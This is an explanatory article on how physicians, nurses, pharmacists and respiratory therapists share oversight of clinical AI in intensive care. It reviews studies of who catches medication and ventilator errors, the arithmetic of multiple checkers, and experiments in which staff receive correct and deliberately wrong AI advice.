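# Multidisciplinary Oversight of Clinical AI and the Division of Responsibility Among Professions

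## Who works with AI in an intensive care unit

Clinical AI is software, usually built with machine learning, that informs or carries out part of a patient's care. Hospitals use it to warn that a patient is getting worse, suggest drug doses, guide ventilators and draft notes. Much of it is used in the intensive care unit (ICU), the ward for patients whose lungs, heart or other organs are failing, because monitors, pumps and laboratories produce so much data about each patient. Physicians, nurses, pharmacists and, in some countries, respiratory therapists care for the same ICU patient at the same time. They all act on the software's output, and all of them can take part in its oversight, which means checking its output and performance with the power to correct, refuse or stop it. Studies can test whether oversight by several professions catches more AI errors than oversight by physicians alone.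 Deciding who is responsible for what when a team relies on AI raises both legal and moral questions.

### Four kinds of tool

A deterioration alert is a model's warning that a patient is likely to become critically ill soon. Sepsis alerts warn of one condition, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Alerts feed into a hospital's rapid response system. One part of such a system detects patients at risk and another, often a rapid response team, treats them, according to *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* (2026). Detection does not require machine learning. Hospitals across NHS England use NEWS2, a score that staff calculate from a patient's vital signs. It leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results, and according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*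 (2026) it produces many false positives.

Who receives an alert depends on how the hospital has set it up. Bose, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Supported Decision-Making in Intensive Care Units*, describe two forms of alert, a pop-up that someone must acknowledge and a dashboard risk figure that updates as new data arrive. The pop-up reaches whoever has the patient's record open, often the bedside nurse. A physician, a senior nurse, or staff in a central monitoring room who follow many patients they have not met may watch the dashboard.

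Medication advice ranges from a simple drug interaction warning to a computed dose. Much of the ICU work concerns sedatives and vasoactive drugs (which raise or lower blood pressure), since staff adjust both in small steps through the day. Bose and colleagues list dosing algorithms for these drugs but note that the algorithms' integration into daily work remains limited. The prescriber, usually a physician, sees the suggestion when writing the order. The pharmacist sees the dose when checking the order, and the nurse sees it when setting the pump, but by then the order may not show that the dose came from software.

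A mechanical ventilator pushes air and oxygen into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone, usually through a tube in the windpipe. Weaning is the gradual withdrawal of this support, and extubation is the removal of the tube. Murali, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical practice, decision-making, and use of clinical decision support systems*, distinguish open-loop software, which recommends settings for staff to accept or reject, from closed-loop software, which changes the settings on its own. In closed-loop ventilation, staff set limits and the machine adjusts the settings within them. Such ventilation was already common when Rose, Blackwood and colleagues (2011), in *Decisional responsibility for mechanical ventilation and weaning*, surveyed 586 ICUs in eight European countries and found that 55% used at least one of four automated modes. Modes of that generation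 mostly follow fixed rules or a model of lung physiology, so they are borderline cases of what people now call AI, but staff have to supervise them much as they would supervise AI.

Newer models predict whether a patient is ready to come off the ventilator. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* (de Lazzaro, Barletta and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage model by Liu and colleagues. The first stage uses 25 clinical features, including demographic data, ventilator settings and vital signs, to predict when the patient can move to spontaneous or supported breathing. The second uses 20 features to predict full weaning or extubation. The model distinguished successes from failures well in testing. There is still limited evidence from prospective studies that such models shorten ventilation or prevent reintubation. Preventing reintubation matters because patients whose extubation fails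 spend longer on the ventilator, have more complications and do worse overall.

Note-writing tools use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, to draft text for the patient record. The staff member who signs the note receives the draft, and everyone who later opens the record sees the signed version. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reported on a national survey in which 31.5% of US hospitals already had generative AI inside the electronic record in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year. These figures cover every use of generative AI in the record, so they are an upper limit for note-writing. A wrong sentence in a signed note can do harm for longer than a wrong alert because colleagues on later shifts will read it as fact.

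### What each profession sees and may decide

A profession's scope of practice is the set of acts its members are licensed to perform. Legislatures and licensing boards set it, and in the United States each state sets its own. Hospitals narrow it further through local policy. Any general description is therefore approximate.

ICU physicians diagnose, choose the treatment, prescribe, and give the orders that others carry out. They have the widest legal scope of practice, but they usually observe each patient less continuously than other staff do, because they see patients on rounds, during procedures and when called. ICU nurses typically look after one or two patients each and stay close to them for a whole shift. They give the drugs, run the infusions, record the vital signs, and notice when a patient is drowsier than an hour ago. Registered nurses are generally not allowed to prescribe,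 but many hospitals have written protocols under which they adjust a sedative or the oxygen supply within stated limits.

Pharmacists check each order against the patient's other drugs, weight, and kidney and liver function, and recommend changes. The prescriber normally has to accept a recommendation before it takes effect, although some jurisdictions let pharmacists change doses or prescribe under set conditions. A pharmacist on the ward can look at the patient and talk to the nurse. A pharmacist in a central pharmacy knows the patient only through the record, which is also where most of the software gets its data.

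Respiratory therapists manage ventilators and airway care. *The usability of ventilators* chose them as test participants because they are the main daily users of ventilators in North American hospitals. *Respiratory Care Scope of Practice*, a position statement by the American Association for Respiratory Care, says they work under the general direction of a physician and carry out the orders of physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. It lists duties that include examining patients, analysing blood gases, inserting and managing artificial airways, starting and adjusting mechanical ventilation, and managing disease "with and without clinical decision support systems". State licensing law, rather than the association, decides how many of these duties a given therapist may perform.

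Many countries have no separate profession of respiratory therapy. In China it became a formal career only in 2019, and *A Care Delivery Model of Temporary Transfer of Medical Workers and Equipment* reports that physicians and nurses do the work in almost all primary and secondary hospitals. In the United Kingdom, respiratory physiotherapists do part of this work. *A proposed framework for point of care lung ultrasound by respiratory physiotherapists* describes them as autonomous clinicians with their own registration.

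Nurses do much of the ventilator work in European intensive care units. Rose and colleagues surveyed units about who made six key decisions about ventilation. Nurses and physicians together chose the initial settings in 63% of units, adjusted them in 88%, and judged whether a patient was ready for extubation in 71%. Without consulting a physician, nurses lowered the oxygen concentration in 68% of units, but raised the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths in only 25%. Practice differed greatly between countries. Physicians alone judged readiness for extubation in 13% of British units and 59% of Italian ones, though the Italian sample was small (34 units from two regions). In units with fewer than one nurse per ventilated patient, the odds that nurses shared in adjusting the ventilator were about one-fifth as high as in other units.

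These figures are old, and they may overstate the nurses' role because nurse managers supplied them. Murali and colleagues cite a Norwegian study in which nursing directors rated nurses' autonomy and influence higher than physicians did. "Collaboration" could also mean anything from a nurse proposing a specific setting to a nurse mentioning that the patient looks better. Still, the differences between countries are large enough that the choice of respondent alone is unlikely to explain them.

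Nurses may have a smaller role in ventilation in units with respiratory therapists. *Multi-factorial barriers and facilitators to high adherence to lung-protective ventilation* (Knighton, Kean and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 47 staff at three ICU sites that used a computerised ventilation protocol. Physicians ordered the protocol and respiratory therapists worked with it. The 12 nurses interviewed said that those two professions were responsible for managing the ventilator, and that they themselves coordinated matters such as sedation with the therapist. A nurse who would adjust the ventilator herself in Zurich might therefore never see the software's recommendation in a unit of this kind. Any claim that nurses oversee a ventilator tool should specify the country and staffing model. None of the 29 studies that Murali and colleagues reviewed examined how staff make ventilator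 decisions when using a decision-support system.

### How often an alert is right

Suppose a hospital runs a deterioration model on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 will deteriorate. The model flags 80% of the patients who deteriorate (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient deteriorates | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Patient does not | 95 | 855 | 950 |
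| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Staff receive 135 alerts, of which 40 are correct. The share of correct alerts, called the positive predictive value, is therefore about 30%, while most readers expect it to be closer to 80 or 90%. It is low because patients who stay well outnumber those who deteriorate by 19 to 1, so a small error rate among the first group produces more alerts than a high detection rate among the second. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients were going to deteriorate, the same model would produce 16 true and 98 false alerts, and about 14% would be correct.

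Real systems can do worse than the example, which requires 3.4 patient work-ups for every true case. *MultiCardioNet*, a paper on predicting cardiovascular deterioration, cites a systematic review by Linnen and colleagues in which statistical and machine-learning models required 4.9 work-ups per true case and older points-based scores required 7.1. The example's sensitivity of 80% is also generous. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages* reports that commonly used warning scores often detect fewer than 25% of events.

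A nurse who dismissed every alert in the table would be right 70% of the time but would miss 40 patients who were about to become critically ill. She cannot tell from an alert alone whether it is false, so she has to look at the patient. She also cannot easily find out that 95 of the hospital's last 135 alerts were false. Someone who collects the results across wards can find that out, and can change the threshold or switch the model off, but does not know how any particular patient looks on a given morning. Overseeing one patient's care and overseeing a tool across a hospital are therefore separate jobs that need different information and powers, even when the same nurse or pharmacist does some of both.

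### Terms for error and blame

Interception is catching an error before it reaches the patient. An override is a professional's decision not to follow an AI output, and it can be right or wrong. Overriding one of the 95 false alerts spares a patient needless tests, but overriding one of the 40 true alerts delays treatment. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. Examples are a physician who signs for a suggested dose that the kidney results on the same screen rule out, and a nurse who lets a grey, sweating patient wait because the dashboard shows a low risk. Following a wrong output is not automation bias if no available evidence contradicts it. Bedside staff (the nurses, respiratory therapists and ward pharmacists in direct, repeated contact with the patient) often have the evidence that contradicts an output. They also work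 with the outputs all day, so they have many chances to catch a machine's error or to go along with it.

Responsibility for a task lies with the person whose job it is, such as the nurse who has to answer an alert. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to an employer, a regulator or a patient. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm. The three can fall on different parties. For example, a nurse who answered a sepsis alert late may have to account for the delay to her regulator while the hospital pays the compensation. None of the three falls on the software, which de Lazzaro and colleagues describe as a support tool without legal autonomy. Tracing a harm to its cause can still be hard. Bose and colleagues give the example of a sepsis alert that comes too late or not at all. The fault might lie in the model, in gaps in the patient's record, in a slow response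 by staff, or in the decision by the hospital (the deployer, or organisation that puts the system into use) to run the tool where it was unsuitable.

### A patient on a ventilator

In a hypothetical case, a patient with kidney failure is on a ventilator in an ICU, and a prediction tool classifies the patient as ready to come off it. The respiratory therapist has seen that the patient's cough is weak, and a patient without a breathing tube has to clear the airway unaided. The nurse knows that the patient recently received a dose of a sedative. The pharmacist knows that this sedative clears slowly in kidney failure and may act longer than usual. The physician gives the order to take the patient off the ventilator.

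## Who caught hospital errors before AI

The physician who gives that order may not know what the therapist, nurse and pharmacist know. Researchers studied much the same situation with human errors, mostly in drug treatment, long before hospital wards used machine learning. The claim that bedside staff catch what physicians miss rests largely on that work.

### Where staff stopped drug errors

In *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events*, Leape, Bates and colleagues (1995) studied drug errors in 11 units, five of them ICUs, at two Boston teaching hospitals for six months in 1993. A companion paper, *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events* (1995), reports 4,031 admissions. Nurse investigators visited each unit at least once a day, asked staff about errors and read every patient's record. The team kept only the 334 errors that had injured a patient or could have.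 It assigned each error to one of four stages: a physician writes the order, ward staff copy it onto the medication sheet and verify it, the pharmacy dispenses the drug, and a nurse gives it.

| Stage where the error arose | Errors | Caught before the patient | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's order | 130 | 63 | 48% |
| Transcription and verification | 40 | 13 | 33% |
| Pharmacy dispensing | 38 | 13 | 34% |
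| Nurse's administration | 126 | 2 | 2% |
| All stages | 334 | 91 | 27% |

Nurses made 86% of the catches and pharmacists 12%. Of the 63 faulty orders that somebody stopped, nurses stopped 55 and pharmacists eight.

The 86% reflects nurses' position in the chain as much as their profession. A nurse at the end of the chain can catch mistakes from all three earlier stages, 208 of them in this study. A pharmacist could catch only those from ordering and transcription, 170 at most, and the physician who starts the chain has nobody else's mistakes to catch. Nurses also checked many orders more than once, since they inspected the copied order and later handled the drug. We therefore cannot infer from these figures how well a physician would have done in the nurse's place.

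The 2% has a similar explanation. Once a nurse starts to give the wrong drug, no other professional is left to catch the error. The team's counting rule also affects this figure. If a physician ordered an overdose, the pharmacy dispensed it and a nurse gave it, the team counted three errors, because each of the three could have prevented the harm. Some of the 126 administration errors are therefore cases in which a nurse failed to catch an earlier error. For example, nurses stopped 10 orders for drugs to which the patient had a known allergy, but gave such drugs to five other patients.

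How many people can still correct a clinical AI's error depends on where the AI enters this chain. If a physician accepts a wrong dose suggestion, a pharmacist and a nurse can still catch it. Closed-loop ventilation acts at the end of the chain, so a wrong change of setting reaches the patient at once, and staff can only notice it afterwards.

Swedish data from two decades later show a similar pattern. Cottell, Wätterbjörk and Hälleberg Nyman (2020), in *Medication‐related incidents at 19 hospitals*, analysed 775 incident reports from 2016 and 2017. Where they could establish the consequence, 59% of prescribing errors did not reach the patient, compared with 14% of administration errors. However, these percentages cover only reported errors, and nurses do most of the reporting. In a subset of 128 reports, nurses wrote 125 and physicians wrote three. An error that a physician noticed and quietly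 corrected would seldom appear in such data.

### A pharmacist joins the round

Pharmacists made only a small share of the catches in Boston because, as Leape and colleagues found, they sometimes lacked the laboratory results and clinical details needed to spot a bad order. Leape's team then tried placing a pharmacist where that information was available. In *Pharmacist participation on physician rounds and adverse drug events* (1999), a senior pharmacist joined the morning round of a medical ICU, stayed on the unit for the rest of the morning and remained on call through the day.

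Researchers measured harm from prescribing errors by reviewing the records of randomly selected ICU patients, 75 from before a pharmacist joined the unit and 75 from after. Preventable injuries from these errors fell 66%, from 10.4 to 3.5 per 1,000 patient-days. In a coronary care unit without the pharmacist, the rate changed little, from 10.9 to 12.4. The pharmacist made 366 recommendations about orders, and physicians accepted 362.

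The study was not randomized, more than a year passed between the two periods, and the intervention took place on one unit of one hospital. A particularly able pharmacist could account for part of the effect. The steady rate in the comparison unit is evidence against a hospital-wide improvement. Injuries are also a better measure than errors caught, because more diligent record-keeping raises the number of catches but does not reduce injuries. Among the studies from before AI, this one comes closest to testing whether physicians plus another profession do better than physicians alone.

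The 99% acceptance rate may mean that the advice was good, or that the pharmacist raised only points that were sure to win agreement. Leape attributed the result to attention. He told the Harvard Gazette (2000) that doctors spend 5% of their time thinking about drugs, and contrasted them with pharmacists, whom he called the hospital's "most underutilized resource".

Later studies had similar results. Klopotowska, Kuiper and colleagues, in *On-ward participation of a hospital pharmacist in a Dutch intensive care unit*, reported fewer prescribing errors and less resulting harm in a health system where ward pharmacists had no established role. Kucukarslan, Peters and Mlynarek (2003), in *Pharmacists on rounding teams reduce preventable adverse drug events*, studied general medical wards in Detroit. Relias Media's *Study confirms importance of hands-on patient care* reports that these events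 fell by 78% there.

### What nurses recover and what reports leave out

*Recovery from medical errors* (Rothschild and colleagues, 2006) examined errors of every kind, not only those in drug orders, that nurses recovered in a 10-bed coronary care unit. Recovering an error meant noticing it and then stopping it or softening its effects. The researchers found 142 recovered errors through incident reports and 150 hours of direct observation, and two physicians rated each incident. Nurses stopped 98 of the errors (69%) before they reached the patient. In the rest, nurses acted in time to prevent harm or keep it from getting worse.

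The study counted only errors that somebody had noticed, 142 in all, so the 69% does not mean that nurses catch two-thirds of all errors. The count also depended heavily on the method. Observers saw 86 recovered errors in 150 hours, about one every hour and three-quarters, while reports collected over 147 days supplied only the other 56.

Estimates of how often nurses rescue a patient from an error vary widely. *Nurses' role in medical error recovery* (Gaffney, Hatcher and Milligan, 2016), a literature review, found studies with rates as high as one error per shift. Other work puts the rate nearer one a week. In a survey reported in *Medical errors recovered by critical care nurses* (Dykes, Rothschild and Hurley, 2010), nurses judged that nearly a quarter of the errors they had helped to stop were potentially lethal. People remember a dramatic rescue better than a corrected label, so the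 share is probably lower among errors in general.

Staff also keep many errors out of the record. For *Attempting to protect self and patient*, Najafi Ghezeljeh, Ashghali Farahani and Kafami Ladani (2023) interviewed 20 ICU nurses, head nurses and supervisors in Tehran. One nurse saw a patient's oxygen saturation falling on the monitor, found him blue, and traced the problem to a wrong oxygen setting on the ventilator. Others said they had found errors by chance. Some hid their own mistakes and confided only in a colleague who would not report them. *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* describes a survey of 2,200 Chinese operating room nurses, of whom 1,551 had seen at least one near miss within a year. Only 31% of these nurses had formally reported one. A hospital that counts its AI errors from incident reports should expect similar underreporting.

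### Nurses' worry as a warning

A nurse can also notice that a patient is getting worse before anyone knows why. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) measured how good that judgement is in *The fifth vital sign?*. Nurses on two medical and two surgical wards at the Mayo Clinic scored their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift, and again whenever it changed. The scores did not go into the medical record. The data cover 3,185 patients and 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift).

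On 492 occasions, a nurse either gave a score of 3 or 4, or gave a 2 and asked for a physician or other prescriber to come to the bedside. Three reviewers who did not know the scores examined each case, and a majority confirmed deterioration in 380 (77%). First-year nurses were right less often than the others (68% versus 79%).

The scores also ranked patients well. The area under the curve, a standard measure of ranking, was 0.92 for transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. This means that a randomly chosen day that ended in a transfer would have a higher worry score than a randomly chosen day that did not about 92% of the time, counting ties as half. Romero-Brufau and colleagues note that most published warning scores do worse. But transfers were rare, at 0.15% of patient-days. A score of 3 or 4 raised the risk 17-fold, but only to 2.6%, so about 97 of every 100 such scores were not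 followed by a transfer. The reviewers' figure of 77% is much higher because they used a criterion that was easier to meet, which was whether the patient was getting significantly worse and would have benefited from a bedside assessment.

Nurses' worry also influenced the outcome it was supposed to predict. A worried nurse calls for help, which can lead to the patient's transfer to intensive care. Early treatment can also prevent that transfer, making a justified worry look like a false alarm. The reviewers examined only patients whom nurses had flagged, so they did not capture cases where a nurse missed a deterioration that resolved on its own. The study also measured whether nurses recognized illness, not whether they caught errors. A nurse may see that a patient is deteriorating without knowing that a wrong dose is the cause. Her worry would still be useful when a dashboard shows a low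 risk, if she formed it by looking at the patient.

These nurses could mostly only ask for help, and being right was often not enough to bring someone to the bedside. When worry rose to 3 during a shift, nurses called a prescriber in 97% of cases, and the prescriber came to the bedside in 38%. At the highest score, the prescriber came in 43% of cases. In the Boston study, Leape and colleagues attributed four errors to the lack of a workable procedure for disputes, such as when a physician rebuffs a nurse or pharmacist who has questioned an order.

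### Respiratory therapists

There is very little evidence about the errors that respiratory therapists catch. None of the studies above counted them, and a nurse caught the wrong ventilator setting in Tehran. In *The Contributions of Respiratory Therapists in the United States of America*, Zaccagnini, Liang and colleagues (2025) gathered 80 articles and 45 other documents on therapists in adult critical care. Much of this material describes roles and technical skills, and they conclude that gaps remain in measuring the profession's effect.

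The case for having therapists help oversee ventilator software therefore rests on their daily work with ventilators and on an analogy with pharmacists. The analogy is reasonable, since both professions concentrate on something that takes up a small part of a physician's day. But a hospital cannot look up how many wrong ventilator settings a therapist would catch.

### Three checkers on paper

The usual argument for having several checkers is arithmetical. If each of three people misses 40% of wrong outputs, and their misses are independent, only 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of the errors get past all three.

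It shrinks quickly if the same thing can mislead everyone. Suppose that in 20% of cases a false output is so convincing, or so well supported by a faulty record, that all three accept it. Call this share *c*. In the remaining cases the three fail independently, each with probability *q*. For each person still to miss 40% overall, *q* has to be 25%, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. The chance that all three miss is

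*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*³ = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³ ≈ 0.21.

About 21% of wrong outputs now get through, more than three times as many as if the checkers erred independently, even though no checker has become less accurate. Adding a fourth or even a tenth checker would barely help, because the share that gets through can never fall below *c*.

More checkers also raise more false objections. If each of three independent checkers wrongly objects to 5% of sound outputs, and any objection halts care, they will halt care for about 14% of sound outputs (1 − 0.95³). The table applies these rates to 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. In its last row, care stops only if at least two of the three checkers object.

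| Arrangement | Wrong outputs missed (of 50) | Sound outputs halted (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 20 | 48 |
| Three checkers, independent misses | 3 | 135 |
| Three checkers, 20% shared failure | 11 | 135 |
| The same three, two must object | 16 | 7 |

If the checkers tend to miss the same errors, the second and third together catch about nine more wrong outputs and halt about 88 more sound ones. Whether the extra checks are worthwhile depends on the consequences of a halt. A pharmacist's phone call about a dose takes a few minutes, while an extra day on a ventilator exposes the patient to real risk.

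The two-objection rule looks attractive in the table, but the table treats the three checkers as interchangeable. If the weak cough were the only reason not to take the patient off the ventilator, only the therapist would know about it, and the therapist's single objection would not be enough to stop the removal.

Differences in what people know can also make the result better than independence predicts. If the pharmacist tends to see exactly the errors that the nurse misses, joint misses fall below 6.4% and could in principle reach zero. The result therefore depends on whether the checkers fail on the same cases, which cannot be determined just by counting them.

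### Two nurses checking one drug

For decades, many hospitals have required a second nurse to check a high-risk drug before the first nurse gives it. In an independent double-check, each nurse verifies the patient, drug, dose and other details without hearing the other's answer.

A trial published in March 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, put 82 nurses from two children's hospitals through simulated drug rounds that contained deliberate errors. Each pair used both single and independent double checking, in random order. Nurses checking alone detected 66.3% of the errors, and pairs checking independently detected 77.7%. If the two nurses' misses had been statistically independent, pairs would have detected about 89%.

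The shortfall is close to the one in the invented example above. For two checkers the formula becomes *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*², and the trial's detection rates fit it when *c* is about 0.2. That value combines everything that makes two nurses miss the same error, including how hard some errors are to see. It should not be applied to other settings, but it suggests that a shared failure rate of 20% is plausible.

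Part of the problem was social loafing, people's tendency to try less hard when they share a task. Nurses with less than five years' experience detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they went first in a pair. The second check did not significantly improve their detection rate (67.0% in pairs, 73.0% alone). Among experienced nurses, the rate rose from 63.2% alone to 82.5% in pairs. Double-checking took about five minutes longer for each set of drugs.

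On real wards, the second check is usually not independent. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give drugs to children in hospital. The nurses almost always carried out the required second check, but the first nurse usually told the second what she should find. These primed checks did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with a single check, and each took 6.4 minutes. When double-checking was optional, nurses who did it made fewer errors. They may have done it when they had time, or choosing to double-check may have made them more attentive.

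Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, list other reasons the second check weakens. Each nurse may leave the responsibility to the other, and a junior nurse may hesitate to question what a senior one has prepared. Many studies also treat a second signature as proof of a second check, which makes compliance look better than it is.

Evidence that double-checking improves outcomes is weak. The best-known systematic review is *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020). As Zhao and colleagues summarise it, only three of its studies were of good quality, and only one of those linked double-checking to significantly fewer errors. After mandatory double-checks for high-risk drugs ended, neither errors nor deaths increased among 4,417 children over 40 months, according to *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, a Hospital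 + Healthcare article by researchers who also ran a simulation trial.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), which studies drug errors, agreed in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that good studies are scarce, but argued that hospitals should still use independent double checks judiciously. Their benefit may depend on the kind of error. NursingCenter's *Lit Review of Independent Double Checks* (2019) reports that in one of the better studies, a second nurse was more likely to notice a wrong vial, but the gain for doses calculated from body weight was not statistically significant. Given these results, a mandatory check of everything seems hard to defend, while a truly independent check of a few dangerous drugs by experienced nurses has better support.

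### What a different profession adds

Supporters of multidisciplinary oversight can reply that a check by two nurses is the wrong test of it. The nurses have similar training and read the same label, so they are likely to overlook the same things. A pharmacist or therapist would bring different knowledge to the same decision.

The causes of the Boston errors support this reply. At the ordering stage, Leape and colleagues attributed 36% of errors to the physician's lack of knowledge about the drug and another 24% to lack of information about the patient. A pharmacist is well placed to supply the drug knowledge, and a nurse can often supply the patient information. Another physician might well have the same gap in drug knowledge. *Strategies used by critical care nurses* reports eight methods of identifying errors that came up in focus groups, including "knowing the patient" and knowing the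 plan of care.

*Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with deliberate hazards in the handling of an opioid, also provides some experimental support. Nurses and healthcare assistants were more careful about expiry dates and the choice of syringe, while physicians more often noticed a documented allergy. Only 55% of all participants noticed the allergy, so having a physician on the team would not have guaranteed that someone caught it.

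However, catching errors does not always require a different profession. Hartshorn comments on a randomised trial of 1,680 patients in six French emergency departments, in which physicians regularly presented their cases to one another. Patients suffered fewer adverse events during the periods when physicians did this. Although both physicians had the same training, this check differed a good deal from countersigning a colleague's syringe, because the second physician had not yet settled on a diagnosis and the first had to explain the case afresh.

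A checker from another profession does not necessarily have different information. The Boston pharmacists, for example, had no laboratory results to check an order against. Clinical AI could recreate that problem. An error in the patient's recorded weight will mislead both the software that suggests a dose and a pharmacist who checks it from the central pharmacy. A nurse who reads "low risk" on a dashboard before she looks at the patient is like a second checker whose colleague has already told her the answer. Studies of human error cannot show how often seeing the rating first will mislead her, so researchers have run experiments with deliberately wrong AI output.

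## Experiments with correct and incorrect AI advice

In an experiment, researchers know in advance which AI outputs are wrong, which hospitals seldom know at the time, so they can count how many wrong outputs staff catch and how many they accept. They also need to measure how staff judge similar cases without AI, because otherwise errors caused by a case's difficulty could be mistaken for automation bias.

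### Nurses judging emergencies from a screen

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, ran the largest of these experiments. They published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025 and summarised it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed 10 historical ICU cases on a screen, much as a nurse in a remote monitoring room would, and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others.

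For every case, participants saw the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details. They judged some cases from this information alone. In others they also saw an AI prediction of the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, or both. The predictions ranged from very accurate to badly misleading, so a single error rate would not adequately describe the AI's accuracy.

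When the predictions were most correct, participants did 53% to 67% better than they did without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. These percentages are relative to how well participants, without AI, distinguished emergency patients from other patients. For example, if their concern without AI averaged four points higher for emergency patients, a loss of 100% would mean that a misleading prediction moved their concern four points in the wrong direction. They would then be about as concerned about an emergency patient as they normally were about a stable one.

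The algorithm did badly on some cases that participants found easy without it. When a misleading prediction accompanied such a case, participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. This fits the definition of automation bias, because the data that contradicted the prediction were on the same screen. According to AI Frontiers, the participants had neither stopped trying nor knowingly left the decision to the AI. Follow-on analyses suggested that they could not reliably tell whether a prediction was right.

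A good average can hide this kind of loss. If a model is right about 90% of patients, and the gain and loss are the middle of each range (60% and 108%), average performance would rise by 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 108 ≈ 43%, but participants would do much worse than before on one patient in ten. The calculation is rough because it treats every prediction as either very good or very bad. Morey, Rayo and Woods recommend testing staff and software together, and looking separately at cases in which the software does well, moderately and badly.

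The results apply less clearly to nurses at the bedside. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes most of the students as undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training, who enrolled in connection with a course. The study included twelve licensed nurses, too few to show whether experience protects against misleading predictions. Participants' ratings of concern also had no consequences, and they could not go and look at the patient. They had only recorded data, which is also what such software works from. The Mayo Clinic nurses whose worry proved a good warning sign worked on the ward and could see and talk to their patients. The Ohio State results are most worrying for staff who watch a dashboard in another room, because they are in the same position as the participants.

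### False approvals and false alarms in the pharmacy

Wrong advice can be to accept something incorrect or to reject something correct. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of error in a randomised trial with 30 licensed pharmacists in the United States. The task was a visual check that pharmacists make before dispensing a medicine. Each pharmacist compared a photograph of the pills in a filled bottle with a reference image and accepted or rejected the bottle, 100 times with AI and 100 times without.

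Half of the pharmacists saw an AI display showing whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched the prescription. The other half saw the same display plus a chart of the model's certainty. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

| Bottle and AI advice | Without AI | Match display only | Match display and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI correctly advises rejection | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
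| Wrong drug, AI wrongly advises acceptance | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI correctly advises acceptance | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI wrongly advises rejection | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

A false approval is the more dangerous error, because the patient may take the wrong drug. Lester and colleagues concluded that showing the model's uncertainty protected pharmacists against this error. But the AI wrongly approved only two bottles per pharmacist, so each group made only 30 of these decisions. The percentages correspond to 25 correct decisions with the uncertainty chart and 23 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison with unaided pharmacists is also imperfect, because they worked on a different set of images.

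The evidence on false alarms is firmer because each pharmacist saw 16 of them, for a total of 240 decisions in each group. Accuracy on correctly filled bottles fell from about 95% without AI to 86% with the uncertainty chart and 81% without the chart. In this task, a false alarm usually leads only to a second check.

The researchers used far more errors than a pharmacist would meet at work. The model identified pills correctly more than 98% of the time, but they included enough of its mistakes to lower this to 79%. (Its advice was right in 82 of 100 trials, because in three it misidentified the pill but still correctly advised rejection.) A pharmacist who met one or two errors in 100 bottles, rather than about 20, would have less reason to stay alert. The experiment therefore cannot show how many false approvals pharmacists would catch in ordinary work.

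*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reported eye movements from a trial with the same design, recruitment and numbers. It appears to be the same experiment, so the two papers should count as one trial. Pharmacists directed 19% to 26% of their fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) at the AI displays. They looked at the photograph of the filled bottle as often as they did without AI, and they spent longer on the original images when the advice was unhelpful. They still examined the pills when the advice was wrong, but false alarms made their decisions less accurate.

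### Prescription review with a language model

Reviewing a prescription is a broader task than matching pills to a photograph, because the pharmacist has to judge whether each drug and dose suits the patient. Researchers have tested whether a language model, a form of generative AI that works with text, helps with this.

In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave six pharmacists in Singapore 40 invented hospital cases containing 91 errors. Half of the cases had 13 or more medication orders. The pharmacists worked with and without Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. When the researchers tested the model on its own, it found 51% of the errors, and only 35% of the problems it flagged were real.

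Pharmacists found 46% of the errors on their own and 61% with the model. The differences between pharmacists alone, the model alone and the two together were not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so the gain may be due to chance. With the model, pharmacists found 66% of the errors that could cause serious harm, about one and a half times the share they found alone. But the share of inappropriate dosages they found fell from 52% to 43%.

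If the pharmacists and the model had missed errors independently, both would have missed the same 26% or so of errors (0.54 × 0.49). Pharmacists who kept all their own findings and accepted every correct flag would then have found about 74%, but they actually found 61%. Part of the shortfall could be because pharmacists and the model tend to miss the same errors, or because pharmacists dismissed correct flags. The result for dosages suggests that pharmacists also overlooked some errors they would have found alone, although six people are too few to be sure.

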